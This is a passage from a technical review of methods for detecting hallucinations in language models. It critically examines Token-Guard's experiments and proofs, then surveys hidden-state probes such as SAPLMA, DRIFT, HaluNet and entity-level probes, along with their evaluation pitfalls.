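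Another measure in the paper, "token-level accuracy", checks whether each token in the answer matches the token at the same position in the reference. A correct answer can score zero if it is worded differently. For example, "The tower opened in 1889" has no word in the same position as "It opened in 1889". The paper also charts factual precision, logical coherence, relevance and conciseness, but the appendix it cites for details doesn't define any of these ratings.

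### Where the gain comes from

Zhu and colleagues removed one part of Token-Guard at a time and measured F1 on two of the sets, using Llama. The last row comes from the main results, for comparison.

| Version | DROP history | RAGTruth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Token-Guard | 68.52 | 43.94 | 56.23 |
| Without the whole-answer stage | 63.05 | 41.05 | 52.05 |
| Without fragment scoring | 60.10 | 39.20 | 49.65 |
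| Without the special prompts | 55.23 | 32.50 | 43.87 |
| Without token scoring | 47.51 | 27.10 | 37.31 |
| Guided decoding | 55.95 | 22.21 | 39.08 |

The special prompts add 12.4 points to Token-Guard's score, most of its 17-point lead over guided decoding on these sets. Without them, Token-Guard is slightly behind guided decoding on the history questions. The prompts include an instruction to rely on the passage, which could well reduce unsupported content, but they also specify the form of the answer. For FinanceBench, they require amounts, percentages and ratios to be in the same format as in the reference. For PubMedQA, they require a verdict followed by one concise sentence. These format requirements can raise word overlap without making any answer more accurate. The paper presents the prompts as part of Token-Guard and does not mention them in its description of the baselines. If the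 baselines ran without them, the main comparison partly measures the effect of the prompts.

Removing token scoring causes the largest loss in this table, 18.9 points. This is the strongest result in favour of the score, though it is unclear what remained after the removal. The fragment score uses the token scores, so removing them affects every later stage. The four losses add up to 42 points, while the full method gains only about 27 points over plain decoding on these sets. The parts evidently depend on one another, so the 18.9 points don't measure what token scoring contributes by itself.

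The table also doesn't show whether the hidden states matter. Testing that would mean setting the cosine's weight in the token score to zero and keeping everything else the same, including the prompts and the repairs. The paper's closest comparison is a chart in which Token-Guard beats a method called "Only Probability" on four datasets, but Zhu and colleagues do not say whether that method had the same prompts and repairs. The Qwen results give some reason to doubt that the hidden states matter. Cosines between hidden states in that family can be so uniformly high that they barely distinguish candidates, yet F1 still rose by almost ten points over plain decoding. Most of that rise may well have come from the prompts and the rewriting.

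The gain also requires more time and tokens. Averaged over four of the sets, Token-Guard took 113 seconds per question and produced about 12,100 tokens, compared with just under 10 seconds and 777 tokens for chain-of-thought. On CovidQA, Token-Guard took 301 seconds. Its memory use was about the same as that of most of the other methods.

Extra computing alone does not explain the lead, because guided decoding took 119 seconds and produced 15,300 tokens but had a much lower F1. However, chain-of-thought could answer the same question eleven times in 113 seconds, and returning the most common answer may be a better use of that time. Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

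### Other models and other rivals

Zhu and colleagues also ran three of the sets on a 3B model (one with about 3 billion parameters) and a 13B model. They call the larger model Llama-3.2-13B-Instruct, but Meta released no Llama 3.2 model of that size, so it is unclear which model they used. The next table gives Token-Guard's F1 minus the F1 of the best other method from the main comparison, so a negative number means Token-Guard scored lower. Predictive decoding ran out of memory on the 13B model, so it has no 13B result.

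| Model | RAGTruth | DROP history | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | −17.0 | +0.9 | +4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +21.7 | +12.6 | +21.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +6.5 | +2.5 | +4.3 |
| Llama 13B | +0.2 | +4.9 | +9.2 |

Token-Guard's heavy loss is on RAGTruth with the 3B model, where it scored 15.66 and chain-of-thought scored 32.70. Zhu and colleagues blame the long passages, which are hard for small models. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scored twice as high on the same passages with chain-of-thought.

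The paper also concludes that Token-Guard "scales favorably" with model size. Token-Guard did better on the 13B model than on the 3B model, but its F1 was higher on the 8B Llama than on the 13B model for all three datasets. Its leads over other methods were also by far the largest on the 8B Llama. One possible reason is that the settings suit that model especially well, since it was the default and probably the one used for tuning.

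An appendix adds three methods that revise or criticise answers. The strongest is Self-RAG, which trains a model to retrieve passages and critique its own output. The paper prints an average of 51.78 for Self-RAG and 51.03 for Token-Guard. However, the seven scores in Self-RAG's row average 49.07, so Token-Guard is actually ahead by about two points, and the arithmetic error makes Zhu and colleagues' own method look worse by comparison. Self-RAG still wins clearly on three of the seven datasets, scoring 42.74 to Token-Guard's 30.80 on FinanceBench, 43.21 to 29.67 on PubMedQA, and 86.70 to 78.54 on HaluEval. The paper's claim of consistent improvements "across all datasets" is true only relative to plain decoding and the weaker methods.

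One experiment measures accuracy instead of word overlap. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning and come without a supplied passage, so it tests whether answers are true, not whether a source supports them. On LLaMA-7B, Token-Guard raised accuracy from 62.3% to 69.4%. In the paper's comparison, DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the predictions of different layers, raised it from 60.1% to 64.1%. Because Token-Guard's baseline was 2.2 points higher, it is fairer to compare the gains, which were 7.1 points for Token-Guard and 4.0 for DoLa, than the final accuracies. The result is modest, but an increase in correct answers is stronger evidence than a larger increase in word overlap.

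### Tuning on the quality of answers

Zhu and colleagues chose the weights by trying fifteen combinations of settings and comparing F1 and time per question. The chosen settings are therefore tuned to the benchmark's reference answers and the available computing budget.

The combination Zhu and colleagues chose has an F1 of 51.03 and a time of 113.29 seconds in the tuning table. Both figures match the reported test results to two decimals. According to the paper, the search used the "full training corpus" of the datasets, but different questions would be very unlikely to produce the same two numbers. Probably either the search ran on the test questions or the test results ended up in the tuning table. If the search ran on the test questions, the test scores would be somewhat inflated, but probably not by much, because Zhu and colleagues rejected seven combinations with a higher F1 as too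 slow.

The search also doesn't show which setting helped. The average F1 is 49.3 for combinations that allow two rounds of whole-answer revision and 54.6 for those that allow four. The extra rounds might explain much of this difference, but so might the fragment weights and the size of the threshold adjustment, which changed along with the number of rounds. Every combination uses one of the same three pairings of these settings, except the one that Zhu and colleagues chose.

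A second table varies the cut-offs, and it contains what may be the best evidence for the score:

| Token cut-off | F1 | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 42.2 to 44.4 | 125 to 138 |
| 0.4 | 49.0 to 51.0 | 111 to 118 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 to 54.1 | 140 to 157 |

Stricter checking goes with better answers. When the token cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.4, F1 rises by more than four points while the time falls, so extra computing can't explain the improvement. A score unrelated to text quality would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But the fragment cut-offs rise together with the token cut-off, so the table, described as "illustrative" in its caption, does not isolate the effect of the token check.

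The published rule for deriving the cut-offs does not reproduce the fragment cut-offs that Token-Guard uses. It does give the 0.7 used for the whole answer, but only because it takes the larger of two numbers, one of which is an assumed factual score of about 0.7. With the stated constants, the result is 0.7 whether the fragment cut-off is 0.43 or 0.75.

### The test that is missing

None of these experiments measures whether supported fragments get higher scores than unsupported ones. Better answers are only indirect evidence of that, because they could also come from the special prompts, the rewriting or the choice among several assembled answers. Replacing the scores with random numbers from the same range, with the rest of the program unchanged, could test how much the scores matter. If F1 stayed near 51, the scores would be contributing little.

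A direct test would score text that people have already labelled. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares a detector's score for every token with annotations of which tokens are hallucinated. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two. This F1 measures detection, while the F1 in Token-Guard's tables measures word overlap, so a system can score high on one and low on the other.

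HaluBench, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used, already had the labels for such a test. Ravi and colleagues built it with 1,000 items each from DROP, FinanceBench and CovidQA, and half of the answers in each group are hallucinated. It also has 900 items from RAGTruth, of which 160 have hallucinated answers. In a check of 200 items from four of the datasets, the labels agreed with human annotators 94% of the time. One could feed these answers to a model, compute Token-Guard's fragment scores, and calculate an AUROC. RAGTruth's annotators marked individual spans, so one could also check whether the low scores fall on the words they marked.

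*LettucePrevent* (2026), which also intervenes during generation, does evaluate its detector separately. It compares the detector with existing ones on text that is still being written, then reports how much the whole system reduces hallucinations. With both results, a reader can tell whether a good outcome came from good detection. The simplest version of the system, which checks numbers by pattern matching, reduces numeric hallucinations by more than 60%.

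As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of Token-Guard. The conference's page for Zhu and colleagues' paper has the abstract but no reviews.

### What the proofs establish

The paper also offers a mathematical argument. Proposition 1 asserts that the token check reduces the expected hallucination of the generated text. The proof by Zhu and colleagues starts from the model's probability $p(a)$ for each token $a$ and lowers it according to a score $F(a)$:

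$$p_{\text{guard}}(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{-\gamma F(a)}}{Z}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the new probabilities sum to one. The proof concludes that the average of $F$ is no higher under the new probabilities than under the old ones.

This is correct, but it is true of any score whatever. As $\gamma$ grows, the average changes at a rate of

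$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[F] = -\operatorname{Var}(F)$$

and a variance is never negative, so the average can only fall or stay the same. If $F$ were the number of letters in a token, the same proof would show that the method reduces the expected number of letters. To get from there to fewer hallucinations, one has to assume that $F$ measures hallucination, which is the very thing in question.

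Suppose two candidates each have a probability of 0.5, with scores of 0.2 and 0.8. With $\gamma = 1$, their new probabilities are about 0.65 and 0.35, and the average score falls from 0.50 to 0.41, consistent with the proof. But if the candidate with the score of 0.2 is the false one, the chance of generating a false token rises from 50% to about 65%.

The proof also does not describe the actual algorithm, which treats a high score as good and accepts or rejects each candidate at a cut-off instead of using these adjusted probabilities. Reversing the sign would repair the proof, which would then show that the average reliability score rises, again whatever score is used.

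The same proof also claims that the method increases the mutual information between the token and the facts, which is how much knowing the facts reduces uncertainty about the token. The proof doesn't derive this, and the claim is false in general. A very strong penalty gives nearly all the probability to the token with the lowest score. This leaves almost no uncertainty about the token for the facts to reduce, so the mutual information goes to zero.

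Propositions 2 and 3 have similar gaps. The proof of Proposition 2 assumes that rewriting the weakest part of a fragment improves it, and concludes that the fragment improves. For Proposition 3, Zhu and colleagues add a term for agreement between candidate answers and choose the answer with the lowest total. If a high score is bad, as in the first proof, this rule penalises agreement, although its stated purpose is to reward it. If a high score is good, the rule picks the worst answer.

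### What the failures have in common

Zhu and colleagues print five failures, and in two of them the passage supports Token-Guard's answer. One question asks for a genus of moth that contains only one species. Token-Guard answered "Indogrammodes", which matches the passage, but the reference answer is "Crambidae", the name of the family. A CovidQA question asks which tests besides oral swabs detected the virus. Token-Guard answered "Blood and anal swab samples", which is correct but omits the patient numbers in the reference, so its F1 would be about 0.25. Both answers count as failures because their wording differs from the reference, so errors in the measure can also lower Token-Guard's score.

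The other three are mistakes that a similarity score is poorly suited to catching. One answer names Buddhists instead of Sikhs as the least prominent religious group in Greater Manchester. Zhu and colleagues do not mention that the question asks about 2008, while the percentages in the passage come from the 2001 census. Strictly, the passage does not support even the reference answer, "Sikh", and the best reply would have been that the passage does not say. Under Token-Guard's instructions for the history questions, the model should refuse to answer in such cases.

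One medical question was whether ultrasound is equal to X-ray for diagnosing fractures in children. Token-Guard's answer was no, on the grounds that X-ray was better at identifying the type of fracture and ultrasound was better at detecting dislocation. Both differences are in the passage, but according to its last sentence, neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The answer is wrong because it ignores this qualification, but it should still look very similar to the passage because it repeats the passage's vocabulary and findings.

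The remaining failure is about the halftime score of a football game. Token-Guard correctly counted two touchdowns for each team, gave the value of a touchdown as 6 points, and concluded that the score was 14 to 12. The reference answer is 14 for both teams. Token-Guard's answer contradicts itself, because two touchdowns at 6 points each would give both teams the same score. But each part is on topic and follows smoothly from the one before, which raises the fragment and whole-answer scores.

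Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Token-Guard is slow on long passages, clusters fragmented input poorly, and handles only text. They add that it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks, which matters for specialised medical questions. Missing knowledge does not explain the halftime answer, however, because the model's own text already contained everything needed to detect the contradiction.

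## Scores learned from labelled answers and labelled spans

Zhu and colleagues wrote Token-Guard's formula by hand and tuned its weights to benchmark results, so the score does not directly use anyone's judgements of what is false. To train a supervised probe, researchers instead collect text, label the wrong parts, and fit a classifier that gives high scores to hidden states from those parts. Its score estimates whatever the labels measured, which may or may not be falsehood.

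### From answers to a probe

Salehmohamed and colleagues built a typical recent example. They gave LLaMA-2-7B passages and questions from SQuAD v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, and stored the hidden states of every layer while the model wrote its answers. They labelled the answers in two ways. The first uses a program that needs little compute. It counts an answer as grounded if the answer contains a reference answer or if a separate small model rates the two as close enough in meaning. When the passage has no answer, the program checks for an admission such as "cannot determine". The second uses a language model, Mistral-7B, to classify whether the passage supports the answer, given the passage, question and answer. They trained the probes on Mistral's labels.

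Both labellers make errors, and a probe can learn those errors from the labels. For example, the program would label "The tower opened in 1899, not 1889" as grounded because it contains the reference answer, "1889". A judge model's errors are harder to predict.

Once the answers are labelled, researchers choose a layer, a pooling method and a classifier. Salehmohamed and colleagues compared five classifiers, from a small network that reads one average over all layers and tokens to transformers that can relate the state of any token at any layer to any other. The transformers separated the two kinds of answer best. Researchers need to make these choices on data separate from the test data, because if they pick the best of 32 layers using the test answers, its score will be partly due to luck.

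Once trained, the probes need no judge or reference answer. They scored an answer in less than 7 milliseconds, while the model took more than four seconds to write it.

### SAPLMA and its true and false sentences

Many later probes build on SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), which Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They argued that hidden states should carry information about truth because a model needs some internal trace of whether the last sentence was true to predict the next words well. For example, after "The sun orbits the Earth", a model is likely to add that this is an old misconception, while after the true version it is more likely to move on to other planets.

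They also explain that a model can write a sentence it could later classify as false because it commits to one token at a time. For example, "Pluto is the" is easily followed by "smallest", because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few ways of finishing that sentence are true.

The argument is plausible for famous misconceptions, but it only gives reason to expect hidden states to reflect what affects the text that follows. An obscure wrong date may not change what people would write next, in which case keeping track of the error would not help the model predict the text.

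To look for the trace, Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 short sentences on six topics. For five topics they filled in sentences from tables, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false versions with a value from another random row, such as 34. ChatGPT wrote the sentences for the sixth topic, scientific facts, and two people checked them. Azaria and Mitchell fed every sentence to OPT-6.7b and to Llama 2 7B and kept one vector from each of five layers between the middle and the end. (The paper does not specify which token it belongs to. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found from the code that it is the last.)

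The classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It has about 1.1 million weights, far more than a logistic probe on the same vector. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning topic-specific facts, such as which cities lie in which countries.

| Topic left out of training | Accuracy, Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | Accuracy, OPT-6.7b, layer 20 |
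|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 81% |
| Inventions | 89% | 73% |
| Companies | 87% | 81% |
| Scientific facts | 83% | 68% |
| Animals | 78% | 61% |
| Chemical elements | 69% | 62% |
| Average | 83% | 71% |

Half of the sentences are true, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The averages are slightly too high because the best layers for each model were chosen using the test results.

Two controls make the result more convincing. The same classifier was only 54% accurate when given sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller model, so the labels were not easy to predict from wording alone. With randomly shuffled labels, accuracy on the training sentences fell from 86% to 62.5%. The classifier had therefore learned a pattern associated with the real labels rather than memorising each sentence, though this control can't establish that the pattern represents truth.

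SAPLMA did worse on text written by a model. OPT generated 245 sentences that made factual claims, and three people checked them on the web. Using the best layer, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%, because it rated about 70% of the sentences as true when just under half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. They suspect that the classifier tends to rate any plausible sentence as true, and nearly all of the model's own sentences are plausible.

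Servedio and colleagues closely reproduced the original figures, but objected that many of the false sentences are not a fair test because a language model is unlikely to write them, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They made a harder set by choosing false values to which the tested model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. On these sentences, the classifier trained on the original data averaged 74% with Llama's layer 16, and one trained on the harder kind averaged 77%. Much of the effect therefore remains when the errors are plausible, at least within the same sentence templates.

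SAPLMA is still used, including to choose between candidates. *LUMOS* (2026) appends each of four possible answers to a multiple-choice question, scores the final token's hidden state, and picks the answer with the highest score. Token-Guard attempts the same kind of selection, but *LUMOS* has the advantages that its score is learned from labels and that each candidate is a complete answer, which can be true or false.

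### DRIFT and the differences between layers

SAPLMA reads one layer at a time, whereas DRIFT, a probe by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, reads four and uses the changes in the hidden state between them. (An unrelated 2026 method is also called DRIFT.) The four layers are at 60, 70, 80 and 85% of the model's depth, or layers 48, 56, 64 and 68 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fixed these percentages in advance and used them for all twelve models they tested.

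The program runs the model on the prompt and the answer together, and averages the answer tokens' hidden states at each of the four layers. That leaves four vectors, $h_1$ to $h_4$, which form six pairs. For each pair, the program computes

$$\phi_{ab} = \left[\; h_b - h_a,\;\; \cos(h_a, h_b),\;\; \|h_b - h_a\| \;\right]$$

In Llama-3.3-70B, a hidden state has 8,192 entries, so the difference does too. The cosine and the distance bring the total to 8,194 numbers per pair, or 49,164 for all six pairs. The program rescales each number to a common range of variation and feeds them to a logistic probe.

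For most of their datasets, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used about 500 answers and trained on 80% of them, so their linear probe has about 120 weights for every training answer. With that many weights, a linear probe can normally fit any labels, even random ones. They therefore penalise large weights and choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which uses each part of the training data in turn as a small test set.

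Each layer adds its update to the vector it receives, so the difference $h_b - h_a$ is the sum of the updates between the two layers, averaged over the answer. The contribution of the first 60% of the layers is present in all four vectors, so it cancels out.

That also means the differences leave information out. A logistic probe computes a weighted sum, and any weighted sum of the six differences can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the four states:

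$$\sum_{a<b} w_{ab}\cdot(h_b - h_a) = \sum_{l=1}^{4} v_l \cdot h_l, \qquad \text{where } v_1+v_2+v_3+v_4 = 0$$

A probe that reads the four states side by side can use any weights $v_l$, while one that reads only their differences is limited to weights that sum to zero. The six differences have 49,152 entries, but only 24,576 are independent, because the three differences between neighbouring layers determine the other three. DRIFT therefore adds only the six cosines and six distances to what a probe could read from the states.

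Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested this with a variant called DRIFT-concat, which joins the averaged states end to end and leaves out the differences. The comparison isn't exact because the variant uses only the layers at 60, 70 and 80%. The missing layer should, if anything, put it at a disadvantage.

| Mean AUROC over twelve models | DRIFT | Joined states |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.669 | 0.718 |
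| HaluBench | 0.879 | 0.883 |

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the joined states did better in all twelve models. On HaluBench they did better in eight models and worse in three, mostly by small margins. Using the differences therefore gave no detectable benefit on these tests, and it seems to have hurt performance on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most of the performance comes from the choice of upper layers.

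A simple probe on one layer, which they call SAPLMA, also roughly matches DRIFT in their controlled tests. This probe is a logistic regression on the last token's state, whereas the original SAPLMA is a neural network with hidden layers, so results for "SAPLMA" in different papers may refer to different classifiers.

### HaluNet, which adds probabilities

Hidden states are not the only thing a model computes for each token. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HaluNet*, combine them with two quantities from the output probabilities. One is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token it produced. The other is the entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over all possible tokens:

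$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

The entropy is 0.33 when two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 when each has a probability of 0.5. A sampled token can have a low log-likelihood even when the entropy is low. In the first case, this happens if the program samples the token with a probability of 0.1, because the model assigned most of the probability to the other token.

HaluNet first processes each signal separately. It averages the log-likelihoods over the answer and turns the result into 64 numbers with a small network, then does the same for the entropies. It takes the hidden states from one intermediate layer and passes them through two convolutional layers that slide along the answer, each combining a token's vector with those of its two neighbours. HaluNet averages over the tokens only after these layers, so it can react to a local pattern, such as an abrupt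 change at a name, that averaging would dilute.

In the last step, HaluNet takes a weighted sum of the three 64-number summaries and passes it through a logistic function. The weights add up to one, and HaluNet computes each from the content of its summary, so the result can depend mostly on entropy for one answer and mostly on hidden states for another.

HaluNet pads short answers to 50 tokens, and the printed formula for its averages divides by 50. If the padding is zeros, as is usual, the score would partly measure the answer's length. For example, a 5-token answer with a true average log-likelihood of −1 would get a computed average of −0.1, while a 25-token answer with the same true average would get −0.5.

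The model that wrote the answers also labels them. It judges each answer three times against the reference answer and any supplied passage, and the majority verdict becomes the label. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contradicts this material or lacks support in it, so the labels don't separate false answers from unsupported ones. The reference answer makes it easier for the model to judge its own work, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of the 284 answers that people also labelled.

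Tong and colleagues compared HaluNet with a plain logistic classifier on the same signals. The table shows the results for questions that came with a passage. Its last column is the overall error rate multiplied by the reported concentration of errors among the riskiest answers.

| Model and questions | Logistic AUROC | HaluNet AUROC | Answers labelled wrong | Labelled wrong in riskiest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
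| Llama3-8B, SQuAD | 0.748 | 0.839 | 17.1% | 49% |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.854 | 0.893 | 10.1% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B, SQuAD | 0.707 | 0.781 | 8.6% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.796 | 0.856 | 15.6% | 53% |

HaluNet, the more elaborate design, has a higher AUROC than the logistic classifier in every row, by 0.04 to 0.09. On the human-labelled answers, it reached 0.874, against 0.835 for the classifier.

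Of the fifth of those answers that HaluNet rated riskiest, 96.5% (55 out of 57) were wrong, but Tong and colleagues had chosen the full set so that about half its answers were wrong. At the error rates in the table, between a quarter and a half of the answers that HaluNet rates riskiest are wrong. The score is useful for deciding which answers to check, but it would be a poor basis for deleting them. Tong and colleagues state that it is not a calibrated estimate of uncertainty.

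### Scoring names, dates and other spans

All the probes described so far give a single score to a whole sentence or answer. Scoring a fragment during generation means scoring a few tokens in the middle of a text, which requires labels for spans that short.

Obeso and colleagues chose entities, such as names, places, dates and citations, as their unit because entities have clear boundaries in the text. Claims are harder to locate, although only a claim can be true or false. A claim often becomes clear only at the end of a sentence, and a paragraph may spread one claim over several places. Checking systems usually rewrite the text as a list of separate claims first, so it is no longer clear which tokens express each claim.

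To get text with plenty of errors, the researchers asked models for long answers about science, famous people, court cases and published research, with as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web, and labelled each entity as supported, not supported, or lacking enough information. The last two labels count as hallucinated, so a correct detail about an obscure person can be labelled the same way as an invented one if Claude finds no adequate support for it on the web.

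Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels in two ways. First, a person independently labelled 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Second, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of these errors but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The second rate can make a large share of the "hallucinated" labels wrong. If 200 of 1,000 entities were wrong and both rates held, Claude would flag 161 wrong entities and 126 correct ones, so 44% of those labels would be mistaken. The true share depends on how common errors are, and natural errors may be easier or harder to catch than planted ones. A high AUROC against these labels is evidence of agreement with Claude's searches and, somewhat less directly, with the facts.

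The basic probe is a logistic function of one token's hidden state at 95% of the model's depth. Training it is difficult because the labels cover whole spans. A label on "born in 2002", for example, trains the probe to flag "born" as well as the wrong "02".

Obeso and colleagues use two penalties because a span labelled as hallucinated can include harmless words. Suppose that the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" in such a span get scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The usual penalty for a token with score $p$ is $-\ln p$, which is 2.30 for each of the first three tokens and 0.11 for the last, so most of the total comes from harmless words. The second penalty applies only to the highest score in the span, so it is 0.11. If the span is correct, the second penalty still uses the highest score and is $-\ln(1-0.9) = 2.30$. Training starts with the penalty on every token, which gives the probe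 plenty to learn from, and gradually shifts to the penalty on the highest score.

The score for a finished span is likewise its highest token score, so the most suspicious token alone determines the result. Token-Guard instead gives more suspicious tokens less weight when it averages over a fragment. In the earlier example of "opened in July 1889", the suspicious word "July" had the smallest share of the average.

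In a stronger version, Obeso and colleagues train the probe together with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. This changes the hidden states so that errors are easier to detect, but it can also change what the model writes. A penalty on changes in the output probabilities limits this effect. With a suitable setting, Llama-3.1-8B wrote almost as before and the AUROC was still 0.89.

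The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The last two columns give the share of errors the probe catches when it wrongly flags 10% of correct items.

| Test set | Linear AUROC | LoRA AUROC | Caught, linear | Caught, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.867 | 0.905 | 65% | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.873 | 0.906 | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.948 | 0.983 | 86% | 95% |
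| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.864 | 0.875 | 69% | 65% |

Obeso and colleagues kept HealthBench out of training, so the HealthBench result is evidence that the probes also work on prompts from a new source. The MATH result is more surprising, because MATH solutions contain few names or dates. Each solution's score is the highest score of any token in it. A longer solution has more tokens that could score high, so if wrong solutions tend to be longer, length could explain some of the MATH result.

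Training on short answers alone is not enough for scoring long ones, although short answers are much cheaper to label. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 below probes trained on long answers, however much data they had. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of those trained on short ones.

Transfer between models worked better. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of five models and tested it on text from the other four. The AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. The reading model has to process the other model's text first, which takes more compute than using hidden states that already exist. Probes on larger models did better, and text from larger models was harder to check. Both results are consistent with the probe comparing the text with information stored in the reading model,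 though the larger models also had more trainable LoRA weights.

Because the probe also works on text that the model reading it did not write, it evidently relies on something any competent model can compute from the text, such as a conflict with stored knowledge or the typical look of an invented citation. If it depended on the writer's uncertainty while writing, it should work much worse on such text.

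The error rates are still high for practical use. Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer short factual questions, and stopped it with "I don't know" whenever the probe's score for a token crossed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe raised accuracy on the attempted questions, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also lost about half of the correct answers.

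Entity labels also miss an important kind of error, in which the entities are real but the relation between them is wrong, as in "The Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon". Claude sometimes labels a longer phrase in such cases, so the probes learn a little about these errors. The probes are not trained to detect contradictions with a supplied document. Obeso and colleagues cite a 2024 probe by CH-Wang and colleagues that detects such contradictions at the span level, in tasks such as summarising documents.

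### What a successful probe shows

A probe that does well on new test data shows that hidden states contain information about the labels, for text of that kind, in a form that the classifier can use. It does not show that the probe has found a representation of truth in the model, because several other properties correlate with error and a probe can do well by detecting any of them. Azaria and Mitchell come close to drawing the stronger conclusion when they write of what the model "believes".

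A detector can get a high AUROC from the difficulty of the question alone. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and is right nine times, then answers a hard one ten times and is right once. A detector could give every answer to the easy question a risk of 0.1 and every answer to the hard one a risk of 0.9, without using any information about the answers themselves. Of the 100 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, it would rank 81 correctly, tie on 18 and rank one incorrectly. With ties counted as half, its AUROC would be 0.90.

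Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, guard against this with a second measure, within-question AUROC, which compares only answers to the same question. The detector in the example would score 0.5 on it. They also keep all ten answers to each question together, in either the training set or the test set. Some earlier work did not, so a probe could raise its test score by learning in training which questions usually get wrong answers.

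Hidden states do contain the information that such a shortcut needs. *FacLens* (2025) uses the hidden states of a question alone to predict whether the model will answer it wrongly, and Singh's probes on mixed Hindi and English did something similar. Both make their predictions before the model has answered, so neither can depend on whether the answer is true.

Servedio and colleagues nearly removed the shortcut by asking OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B each TriviaQA question ten times and keeping only the questions that the model got right about half the time. The question then gives almost no hint about whether a particular answer is right. SAPLMA classifiers trained on these answers reached average accuracies of only 55 to 60%, depending on the model and layer. Servedio and colleagues suggest that accuracy was low because open trivia answers involve subtler facts than the original sentences, but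 the missing shortcut explains the result at least as well. The experiment used two older models and the original classifier, so a better probe might be more accurate.

The entity probes only partly avoid the problem. They give different scores to different names in one answer, but their AUROC compares entities across all answers, so a probe would still raise its AUROC by rating everything about an obscure court case as risky.

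Probes may also rely on familiar wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order or translating them into French or Spanish. On the original SAPLMA sentences, probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached AUROCs of at least 0.96. Probes did worse as the altered text became less probable under the model. This held for all four model families and all the datasets in the study, and even for questions that the model answered correctly in a normal test.

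Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so a mismatch between training and test data can't explain why the signal weakens. They conclude that the model's representation of truth depends on how closely a statement resembles the model's training data. Some alterations may also have changed the meaning, since a typo in a name or number can make a true statement false. But word order should not affect whether a sentence is true, and a signal that weakens when only the wording changes at least partly reflects wording. According to the same paper, Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that SAPLMA's classifiers fail on negated versions of the sentences they were trained on.

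When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluBench and tested it on five other datasets, its AUROC fell from 0.80 to between 0.48 and 0.60. This drop also suggests that DRIFT did not learn a general direction for truth. If it had, more of its performance should have carried over, even allowing for the different kinds of labels. Obeso and colleagues' probes, however, worked well on unseen HealthBench prompts, perhaps because their training data was broad and varied.

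A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. That information may be a by-product that has no effect on what the model writes next. Testing this requires changing the hidden state and observing whether the output changes. A truth signal reflects only what the model has learned, so if the training data contained a wrong date, even the best possible probe might rate that date as safe.

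A probe that only recognises hard questions is useful for deciding which answers to send to a human checker, but not for choosing between candidate fragments, because all the candidates answer the same question. A probe for choosing between fragments needs a high within-question AUROC, preferably measured on unfinished text.

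## Scores that need no truth labels

To train a supervised probe, someone has to label which answers are false, which is slow in specialist fields and impossible for questions that nobody can answer yet. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 instead use a proxy for truth that a program can compute. EigenScore and semantic entropy measure how consistent a model's answers are when it is asked the same question several times. HaloScope uses the position of an answer's hidden state relative to those of many other answers. The methods and the models in the original experiments are old by now, but 2026 papers still use the methods as baselines.

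### EigenScore: the spread of hidden states

A model that has learned a fact will usually state it every time it is asked, while a model that is guessing will probably give varying answers. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures this variation in the model's hidden states instead of its words.

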